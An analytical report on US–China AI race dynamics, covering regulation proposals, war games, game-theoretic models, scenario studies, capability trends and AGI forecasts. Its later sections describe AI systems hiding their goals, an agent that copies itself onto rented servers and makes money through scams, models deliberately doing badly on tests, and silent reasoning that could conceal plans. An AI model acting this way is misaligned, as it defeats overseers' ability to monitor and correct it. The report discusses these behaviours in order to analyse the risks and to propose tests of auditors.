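The story begins with an international agreement, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since changed their minds about where to start. In August they suggested regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules. Companies could, for example, reserve 70% of their compute for customers, or automate research only with models at least nine months old. The second rule would keep a company from immediately using each new model to build the next. On 30 September Kokotajlo told senators that companies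 should cut the share of compute they use for AI research from about half to about 10%.

They argue that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from American models and research. The argument is strongest while China is behind. If Chinese companies caught up, American rules alone would slow only American companies, and a deal would be needed again.

On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", which Beijing calls simply an AI dialogue. IFP recommends using these talks to prepare ways of verifying limits on AI. Preparing early would be valuable even without a deal, because verification hardware takes years to develop and a crisis might leave only months to prepare.

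When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions, but Trump rejected global regulation of AI. The military pledge is much narrower than Plan A and does not slow research. It is also harder to check, because an inspector would have to see inside another country's command system.

The American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect on the same day. To comply, data centres need customer records much like those inspectors would use under Plan A. But Washington aims to keep China away from the chips, while Plan A would have both countries count them together.

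## What war games and formal models say about how leaders would choose

Plan A requires two rival governments to hold back just when racing looks most rewarding. No government has faced that choice yet, so researchers study it with war games and formal models. In a war game, people play the leaders and decide what to do as a crisis unfolds. A tabletop exercise is a war game that consists mostly of discussion. In a formal model, the modeller uses numbers to represent what each side wants and fears, then calculates which choices follow.

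### Intelligence Rising

In the tabletop exercise Intelligence Rising, some players govern the United States or China, and others run AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft or Baidu. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games over four years.

Races made the simulated world less stable, and players needed international cooperation to reduce the risk of catastrophe. They often negotiated agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. Governments also struggled to reconcile their interests with those of the companies.

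These are patterns the facilitators noticed, which is weaker evidence than a count of how each game ended. A facilitator who already thinks races are dangerous may mostly remember the games that went badly.

### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND's Infinite Potential exercises are short enough to repeat with many groups. Ten to sixteen people spend two hours discussing a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They usually play senior officials on the US National Security Council and recommend a response to the President. Halfway through, they get more news, usually bad. Girven, who works on the exercises, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 hours across all players. RAND now says on its page *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has run hundreds.

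*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a game about a race with China. In the game, American intelligence first reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for help.

The players had to judge whether either claim was true. Many wanted to invest in the American companies and relax energy regulations, and some suggested giving the companies classified data. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to act aggressively, and faster than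 the government's normal procedures allow.

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Smith and colleagues report that players in all four runs argued about whom to blame, because different culprits called for incompatible responses. If China had done it, they wanted to prepare for a confrontation around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help to shut down networks. They also favoured more aggressive measures because they feared further attacks. In the second half of the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

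RAND has also run games about biological weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 players, whose proposals included early warning systems for outbreaks. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, one in each country, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In these games, the governments depended on what the AI developer chose to tell them.

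### The AI Futures Project's games

The AI Futures Project runs longer games, which can take six hours or more. Players have time to bargain, betray each other and change their minds, but the game master still has to decide on the spot whether an unexpected plan works.

Kokotajlo and colleagues used war games to write *AI 2027*, and the games helped them notice moves they might have missed. Because the scenario was based partly on the games, they aren't independent evidence for it. A game played after publication would also be weak confirmation if the players had read *AI 2027* or the game master used its assumptions about how fast AI improves.

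### What a game can and cannot show

A war game can reveal that a plan depends on something nobody has prepared. In the Robot Insurgency runs, for example, players wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure but had no good list of it.

A game can't show how likely its premise is. RAND's designers decided that rogue AI agents had caused the attack, so the players' belief in a rogue AI is no evidence that one will appear. Designers also choose how much time players have and which options the players' fictional staff suggest. Players who are offered a cyberattack and sanctions, but not a phone call to Beijing, will probably choose the cyberattack more often.

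The choice of players matters as much. About 50 people took part in the four Robot Insurgency runs. Of these, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and only seven were current or former top officials. One group had a single person with government experience and nine junior analysts. Analysts may know more about AI than a cabinet secretary, but they have less practice at making decisions that could end their careers.

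Everyone in these RAND games also plays the American side, which makes sense for an exercise about American preparedness but can't show how Chinese leaders would respond to an offer or a threat. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 cyber exercise in which members of Congress played Washington and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. An agent like this may imitate past operations well, but it has no precedent to learn from for a decision to halt AI research.

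Small numbers of runs are a further problem. Suppose no agreement survives in any of 25 games. If agreements really survived in 11% of such games, this would still happen about one time in twenty, since

0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05.

Even 11% would be the rate only among those players under those rules. Games are better for finding out what a decision depends on. In Two Moonshots, the decision depended on how players weighed the advantage of being first against the risk of a catastrophe.

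### The race as a two-player game

A simple game shows how those two judgements interact. Two countries each choose to race or pause. Winning is worth 1 and losing 0. If both pause, each gets 0.5, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. Any race, even by one country, carries a 15% chance of a catastrophe in which nobody wins and each country's payoff is −L. The numbers are illustrative.

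A country that races against a pausing rival wins safely 85% of the time. With L = 1, its expected payoff is

0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 1 = 0.70.

The table gives one country's payoff in every case.

| What the two countries do | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| It pauses, the rival races | −0.15 | −0.45 |
| Both race | 0.275 | −0.025 |

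With L = 1, racing is better whatever the rival does. A country that races gets 0.70 instead of 0.50 if its rival pauses, and 0.275 instead of −0.15 if its rival races. So both countries race and get 0.275 each, although each would have got 0.50 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. Researchers at RAND developed the idea in the 1950s, and a recent RAND study finds that the race to AGI could have the same structure.

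With L = 3, racing against a country that pauses yields only 0.40, so neither side gains by breaking a shared pause. But if the rival is going to race anyway, pausing is still a mistake, because the country runs the same risk with no chance of the prize. Both "everyone pauses" and "everyone races" are therefore stable, and the outcome depends on trust. If q is the probability that the rival will pause, pausing is better when

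0.50q − 0.45(1 − q) > 0.40q − 0.025(1 − q),

which means q has to be above 81%. A government that is 75% sure of its rival should race, even though it would prefer a shared pause. Inspections could help by raising its confidence past that point.

The prisoner's dilemma becomes a problem of trust when L passes about 2.3. If L is 10, a government needs to be only 27% confident that its rival will pause in order to pause itself. Fear of catastrophe can therefore partly substitute for trust, if both governments feel it.

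### An early model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already modelled a race to build dangerous AI in "Racing to the Precipice", published in a journal in 2016. In their model, each competitor chooses how much safety to give up for speed, rather than just whether to race or pause, and the winner's choice determines the risk of disaster. A competitor that is slightly behind can win by being slightly less careful, which gives the leader a reason to be less careful too.

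In the model, adding competitors makes the race more dangerous, and knowing more about a rival's progress can too. A team that learns it is just behind knows that a little recklessness could win the race, which it couldn't tell without that information. This is a problem for proposals that rely on openness, like Plan A. But Plan A also limits what each side may do with the information, and the model includes no such limits.

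### Four strategic worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to the question of when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a country's own interest. In its model, each country either races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if that country wins, or pauses, which carries no risk if it wins. The 15% is loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. In one analysis of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. These answers are informed guesses, so the 15% is uncertain.

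The model has four main quantities:

- Δ is the capability gap between the front-runner and the laggard.
- W is the winner's advantage. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- C is the cost of losing control of a superintelligence, compared with the value of a safe win.
- σ is the uncertainty about who will win.

If both countries make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability

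P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

Racing while the rival pauses has the same effect as adding 0.15 to a country's capability. With σ = 0.1, this raises an evenly matched country's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

Each country has two risk thresholds, which are the values of C above which it would rather pause. Let p be its chance of winning if both make the same choice. If the rival is pausing, it pauses too when

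C ≥ (W / 0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))(1 − p) − 1.

If the rival is racing, it pauses only when

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)(1 − p) − 1.

For evenly matched countries with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both countries race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between the thresholds, a shared pause and a race are both stable, as in the simple game with L = 3. They call this Trust. Above 8.9, in Safe Harmony, each country pauses whatever the other does. If one country has a large lead, Subversion is also possible, where the front-runner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

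The table applies the same formulas to three capability gaps, with W and σ unchanged. It shows the values of C that lead to each world.

| Front-runner's chance if both choose alike | Preemption | Subversion | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | Never | 1.6–8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | Never | 2.8–4.3 | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | 1.4–3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |

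Roussel and colleagues' formulas suggest that a moderate lead can be harder to manage than no lead, because the country that is behind has more to gain by racing. At C = 2, evenly matched countries can keep a shared pause. If the country ahead has a 73% chance of winning, the country behind would break that pause, because racing gives it a payoff of 0.34 and pausing only 0.27. This differs slightly from their own statement that the temptation to race is greatest when the countries are evenly matched.

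A smaller prize makes a pause easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, evenly matched countries can keep a shared pause once C reaches about 0.8 instead of 1.6. More uncertainty about the winner also helps. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the threshold for Safe Harmony from 8.9 to about 2.2, because cutting corners gives a less reliable advantage.

The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in the formulas the two countries' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so one of them always builds it. The model therefore doesn't show how leaders would behave if they thought both countries might fail.

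Pausing in the model also means developing AI more slowly and carefully, rather than stopping, since a country that pauses while its evenly matched rival races still has an 18% chance of winning safely. The Safe Harmony result therefore supports careful development better than it supports a ban. It depends on the pausing country having some chance of winning, because a country with no chance against a racing rival would never gain by pausing alone, however large C was.

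Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, which would bring a stable moratorium closer. They point to the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, the new AI safety institutes, and President Biden's order requiring developers to share safety test results. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Leaders' estimates of W may also rise along with C, because a president who comes to believe in superintelligence may want it more as well as fear it more. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence. These are reasons to check the paper's optimistic reading of recent history, though they don't affect its algebra.

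### Root's sequence of games

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which sabotage is a possible move. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but in the stable outcome they sabotage each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each addition makes the rivalry worse.

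The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps people cooperate. Suppose two countries play the simple game with L = 1 many times, and both race forever after anyone breaks the pause. The cheat gets 0.70 once and then 0.275 a round instead of 0.50. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of another round is at least

(0.70 − 0.50) / (0.70 − 0.275) ≈ 47%.

But the threat of future punishment deters cheating only if the victim will still be able to punish. In a race that might give one side a decisive strategic advantage, a side that cheats can hope its victim will never be able to retaliate. Each round may also give the cheating side a chance to strengthen its position for the next.

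The last version of Root's model adds dangers that build up over time, including misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems. These could lead the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation, much as a higher L does in the simple game. Root, like Roussel and colleagues, finds that self-interest can support restraint, but only if leaders fear the technology itself as well as their rival.

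### Superpowers and middle powers

Two-player models leave out countries such as Germany, India and Brazil, which a race could also endanger. In 2025 Alex Amadori and co-authors examined superpowers and middle powers together. They expect the superpowers to race for an overwhelming advantage unless there is an international agreement that can prevent dangerous AI. If such an advantage is possible, they expect the race to end with one superpower dominating the world, a trailing superpower starting a war to avoid defeat, or people losing control of AI.

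Middle powers are too weak to win the race or stop it alone. Their safety depends on a superpower winning without a major war, keeping control of its AI and then respecting their independence. If each step had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be only 51%. Middle powers therefore have a strong reason to want an agreement even if the superpowers are willing to risk a race.

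Weaker states still have some leverage over a racing superpower. The Netherlands can withhold chip-making machines, and a coalition could deny the superpower minerals, markets or sites for data centres. These measures would put more pressure on the superpower in a long race than in one that ended within months.

### What the models leave out

Roussel and colleagues treat a country as one rational player, but they acknowledge that presidents also compete in elections. A president might break a pause to look strong before an election, or sign one because voters are frightened. The Two Moonshots players disagreed sharply even though they all played advisers to an American president. The country's choice could depend on which adviser the president trusted.

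The simple models also assume that both sides know the risk and agree on it. With L = 3, a shared pause is stable only if each country thinks a race carries at least a 12.5% risk of catastrophe. If American leaders believe the risk is 15% and Chinese leaders believe it is 5%, China expects a payoff of 0.80 from racing while the United States pauses, so it will break the pause. Persuading a rival that the danger is real may therefore matter as much as persuading it that one's promise is sincere. But evidence about alignment is hard to share convincingly, because a warning from the leading country looks like an attempt to protect its lead.

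A single prize makes the race seem more final than it may be. The loser might build its own superintelligence a year later, perhaps less carefully. If two countries each build one with an independent 15% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.85² ≈ 28%.

Winning safely would then be worth less than 1, which would make racing less attractive, unless the winner could stop everyone else. Countries would also have less reason to race if a lead brought only modest advantages, as the calculation with a smaller W shows.

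Leaving out companies may be the most serious simplification, because companies do the research. A company can gain most of the profit from a successful race while the rest of the world bears most of the cost of a catastrophe, so its L may be much lower than its government's. A government that wants to pause has to make its companies obey and convince its rival that they have. Suppose a rival country has five leading companies, each 90% likely to keep to a pause independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is

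0.9⁵ ≈ 59%,

well short of the 81% confidence that the simple game requires with L = 3. A government could raise that figure by merging its companies or inspecting them closely. Intelligence Rising, which puts companies in the game, gives players a chance to discover this problem for themselves, but no two-country model can.

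## The assumptions that separate the scenarios, and the evidence on them

The eight scenarios differ in their assumptions about how fast AI improves AI, how large a lead is and how long it lasts, how many people control the best systems, whether rivals can detect and stop a project, and whether AI systems follow their makers' aims. The table lists the assumptions each scenario depends on.

| Scenario | AI-driven progress | The leader's advantage | Control of the best AI | Can rivals see and stop a project? | Does AI follow its makers' aims? |
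|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret race | Very fast | Months on the calendar, years of progress | One company, then a small committee | They can spy on it but not stop it | No in the race ending, yes after the slowdown |
| National project | Fast | Months, and decisive | One government | Not in time | Yes, if the leader spends time on safety |
| Sabotage | Fast, but slow enough to react to | Decisive unless rivals prevent it | A few large, exposed projects | Yes | Doubtful, which is another reason to attack |
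| Seizure of a state | Moderate or fast | Large over others in the same country | A handful of people | Often too late | Yes, it obeys the plotters |
| Economic dominance | Fast enough to automate physical work | Lasts years because others can't copy it | One country or bloc | They see it but don't stop it | Yes |
| Slow spread | Slow | Short and worth little | Many firms and countries | Rarely matters | Mostly |
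| Gradual loss of influence | Slow or fast | Not needed | Many firms and governments | Everyone sees it, but nobody can stop it alone | Yes, but it serves narrow interests |
| Verified slowdown | Fast unless governments hold it back | Small enough to bargain away | Two governments and many companies | Yes, through inspections | Not reliably until researchers solve alignment |

The same evidence can make one scenario less likely and another more likely. Progress in alignment, for example, would reduce the main danger of the secret race but could make a coup easier, because a coup requires AI that does what the plotters tell it.

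### How planners vary the assumptions

Planning bodies hold some assumptions fixed and vary others. In RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) assumed that AGI is possible and will transform the world. They varied who develops it and who gains, which gave eight futures.

| | United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development stops |
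|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race closely | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In the first scenario, companies in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI. The scenario also depends on defences keeping up with new weapons, American firms and agencies adopting AI quickly, and the allies jointly keeping chips from their adversaries.

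Pavel and his co-authors, who tested their drafts in 26 interviews, call the degree of centralisation crucial in determining who gains. Their grid is not evidence for this, because they filled every cell on purpose. They also chose the futures for their impact rather than their likelihood, and acknowledge that the two axes are linked. Cheaper training, for instance, would let more actors build AGI and make export controls less effective.

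The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, began with nine yes-or-no questions, including whether AI agents can make AI research as a whole at least three times as fast and whether one developer is at least a year ahead of the rest. The questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers, and the Centre discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. For example, it ruled out every set with an arms race but no automated AI research, which is a quarter of the 512. That seems too strict, because governments can race towards something they only believe is close.

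The think tank also left out a scenario in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. It considered this outcome plausible but thought misuse mattered more to policymakers. The number of gloomy scenarios in the set therefore doesn't show how likely a gloomy future is.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) tells the five resulting stories, each with two endings. In the first, AI companies run short of good data, and one makes a last, enormous training run. If it fails, investors pull out and people gradually find good uses for cheap AI. If it succeeds, an open-weight competitor catches up within four months, and hackers soon remove that model's safeguards. In the other four stories, a few American companies dominate, a scare leads to international cooperation, the United States and China enter an arms race, or AI speeds up its own development.

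In the cooperation story, the success of an agreement between the United States and China depends largely on how well researchers understand their models, since the same agreement precedes both endings. An AI agent copies itself onto rented servers and makes about $140,000, mainly through scams and theft, before its developer shuts it down. The two countries eventually agree not to release more capable models to the public, though both keep developing them. In one ending, researchers invent an accurate lie detector for AI, which helps them solve alignment, and dozens of countries set up a licensing system. In the other, models stop reasoning in readable text, outside scientists can't study the unreleased ones, and both governments begin to loosen the ban within about two and a half years.

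The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) scores five futures from 1 to 5 on capability, distribution, security, adoption, job displacement and global cooperation. It gives no likelihoods and assumes no new action by the British government. Two of its futures, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, have the same low score for capability but differ in who gains:

- In Slow Burn, shortages of computing power and data slow progress after 2028. Defences mostly keep up with attacks, and China narrows the American lead through its factories and energy supply.
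- In Open Frontier, a geopolitical conflict disrupts chip supplies and businesses turn to cheaper open-weight models. China becomes the leading AI supplier outside the United States and Europe, and attackers generally outpace defenders.

The present balance of power changes in both futures, even though AI progress slows. Take-Off, the office's fastest future, is close to *AI 2027* and includes an arms race and AI systems that conceal their goals.

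MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes four paths that differ in what governments do. In the first, countries build the means to halt AI development and probably use them. In the second, the United States races for control of the technology. In the third, governments mostly leave companies alone, and in the fourth, rivals hold each other back by threatening sabotage. MIRI's *Summary* judges that only the first path avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

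That ranking follows largely from the premise that companies will soon build AI better than any expert and will not know how to control it. If that premise is right, a national project fails even if it wins the race, because the AI ends up with the power. A reader who thinks alignment is likely to succeed would still worry about war and dictatorship under a national project, but would find a long halt much harder to justify.

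MIRI's more modest proposal is to build an "off switch" first, meaning the laws, inspectors and chip monitoring that a halt would require. Governments could build one without agreeing that a halt is necessary, so the proposal could appeal to officials who are unsure how fast AI will improve. MIRI warns that chip monitoring will become less promising if the supply chain expands first.

### How fast AI speeds up AI research

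METR's time horizons are the most widely used measure of what AI agents can do on their own. The Government Office for Science reports that the best models succeeded half the time on software tasks about 4 minutes long in March 2024 and on tasks 12 hours long in February 2026.

At that rate, the time horizon doubled about every three months. But measured from March 2023, when GPT-4 managed about 3.5 minutes, the doubling time is about four and a half months. Going from 12 hours to one working month, about 167 hours, takes 3.8 doublings. If each doubling takes three months, AI gets there in early 2027, and if each takes seven months, as METR once estimated, it gets there in spring 2028.

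The choice of tasks also affects the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how a new set of tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. The ratio between the two models therefore rose by a factor of

1.55 / 0.43 ≈ 3.6,

which is nearly two extra doublings, although neither model had changed. The latest measurements are the least certain, because METR has few tasks long enough to defeat the best models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached that limit in spring 2026.

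A 50% success rate is also too low for most work. If a model succeeds on 50% of 12-hour tasks and 80% of 2.4-hour tasks, the S-shaped curve that METR fits to each model's results implies a 99% success rate only on tasks of about three and a half minutes or less. Such a model could still be very useful in research, where a computer can often check the answer and try again, but much less useful in a hospital.

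The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts that this growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies have been rapidly increasing the computing power they use for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. They can raise its share of their computing power from 1% to 50% only once. After that, the computing power used for reinforcement learning can grow no faster than their total supply.

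Time horizons measure what AI can do, not how much it speeds up research. Anthropic has published evidence that bears more directly on the speedup. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it used ratings made by its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It also found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

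The two findings are compatible. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to take over half the work. At 90% the pace could rise tenfold, provided that the remaining work, such as waiting for experiments, didn't expand. "Leading" work under human supervision is also some way short of doing it instantly, so the real gain is probably smaller.

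Progress as a whole hasn't clearly sped up in 2026. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. But that speedup began well before AI led much research, so other improvements must explain most of it. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in a September 2026 essay, "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?", that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat.

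A steady index doesn't rule out a later acceleration, since 1.35 times the normal pace would be hard to see in one year's scores. The evidence for a self-accelerating loop would be much stronger if the index rose by 30 points a year while the companies' supply of chips grew no faster than before. If AI led nearly all the research and the index still rose by 15 points a year, sceptics would have good reason to say that experiments and computing power determine the pace of progress.

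### What the two camps wrote together

In their joint 2025 article, *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, that alignment was unsolved, and that AI should not control critical systems. They also expected AI to reach top scores on most existing tests soon, though it might still fail at mundane tasks.

Another record test score can't settle the dispute if both camps expect high scores. They disagree about whether AI that learns and works as independently as the best people will arrive soon, and about how fast it could then improve and change the world. A better test would be whether AI can learn a job at an ordinary company the way a new employee does, without engineers preparing the work for it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they would have to give up their framework if such systems became common within a few years. The case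 for *AI 2027* would be much weaker if companies automated most of their research and such systems still didn't appear.

### Forecasts of AGI

Experts' forecasts of when AGI will arrive are decades apart, partly because they define it differently. RAND Europe (2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. The Forecasting Research Institute used a stricter standard when it surveyed experts in spring 2026, requiring AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

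The institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for a group of forecasters with strong records. Taken together, the experts' figures imply roughly a

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

chance of AGI by 2050.

In July 2026, the median estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a more demanding kind. Kokotajlo gives even odds of reaching a narrower milestone, AI that can replace a company's programmers, by mid-2028.

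Small changes in a question can also produce very different answers. In a survey of AI researchers that Pavel and colleagues cite, the combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every human task better and more cheaply by 2047. Other researchers, chosen at random, answered a question about automating every occupation, and their combined forecast put the 50% date at 2116. An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year difference suggests the answers depended heavily on the wording.

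The Forecasting Research Institute found that AI had been improving on tests faster than the median expert it surveyed had expected, which is a reason to take the earlier dates seriously. But an expert who underestimated AI's test scores could still be right about how long it takes to automate whole professions.

### How large the leads are

A lead in months is usually the gap in test scores divided by the rate at which the best score is rising. If the best score rises by 15 points a year, a model 5 points behind trails by four months. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models also trail the best closed ones by about four months.

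Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, yet estimates of China's overall lag are closer to seven or eight months. One possible reason is that the estimates use different tests and compare different models. A model trained on a competing model's answers may also do better on tests than on unfamiliar work.

The gap also depends on the date. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 in late September 2026, while the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46 for its best open-weight model. The top American score at the start of that month was 53, which would have put Xiaomi 7 points behind instead of 12.

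By all these figures, China is less than a year behind, which the Centre for Future Generations counts as a narrow American lead. No American company is close to the think tank's threshold for a clear front-runner, which is a full year ahead of everyone else. But these figures compare only public models, and the leader's real advantage could be larger. In the think tank's fastest scenario, the leading company releases an open-weight model that is five months behind its best internal one. A rival four months behind the released model would be nine months behind the internal one.

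MIRI adds that even the leader may not know how far ahead it is, because a model can deliberately do badly on tests. Underestimating the lead can be as dangerous as overestimating it, because a government that thinks its lead is small will be less willing to pause.

The clearest sign of a lasting lead would be a system that no competitor could match for a year, even after learning what it could do. A Chinese company overtaking American companies with models trained on Chinese chips would be evidence against lasting leads, and would weaken the case that export controls can preserve an American one.

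### Concentration, detection and alignment

Several American companies are within about two months of one another in frontier AI, so nobody has a monopoly yet. But they depend on the same few suppliers of chips and data centres, and one government has authority over all of them. Control can therefore be more concentrated than development, as it was when an American order shut off Anthropic's newest models in June 2026.

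If the leading companies merged into one project, or all kept their best models for internal use, that would be strong evidence of concentration. An open-weight model as good as the best closed one would be evidence of a wider spread, provided there were also enough chips outside a few countries to run it. Chips matter because a ministry that can download a model but can't run many copies has far less power than a company with a million chips.

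Rivals can know that a project exists without knowing what its models can do. In the Centre for Future Generations' arms race scenario, satellite images show vast Chinese construction sites and leading researchers go silent on social media, so outsiders soon work out that there is a secret project, but nobody can verify its models' capabilities. Threats of sabotage and a verified slowdown both require knowledge of those capabilities, although a simple halt requires much less of it.

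Governments could test whether inspectors can find secret AI training before relying on them to verify a slowdown. One side could run a secret training project, with the other's consent, while the other's inspectors tried to find it. If inspectors repeatedly found such projects, a verified slowdown would be more credible. If they missed one using even 1% of a country's AI chips, a government would have good reason not to sign a slowdown agreement.

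The evidence on alignment is mixed. The agents that broke into real systems in 2026 showed that companies can lose control of their models, but not that the models had lasting aims of their own. Models can now do a lot without writing out their reasoning, which is more worrying because developers read that reasoning to look for signs of deception.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's leading model of September 2026 this way. The length of task the model can complete half the time is probably between 15 and 40 minutes of a person's work, though the tests were almost too easy to give a precise figure. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 by the end of the decade. A model that can do half an hour of human thinking without writing out its reasoning could more easily hide a plan if it had one.

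Researchers could also test auditors by giving frontier models hidden aims and asking the auditors to find them without hints. If the auditors succeeded repeatedly, including with models that could reason silently, there would be much better grounds for trusting AI with research or security. Finding a model that pursued the same hidden aim across many unrelated tasks, and changed its behaviour when it thought people were watching, would be strong evidence for the kind of misalignment in *AI 2027*.
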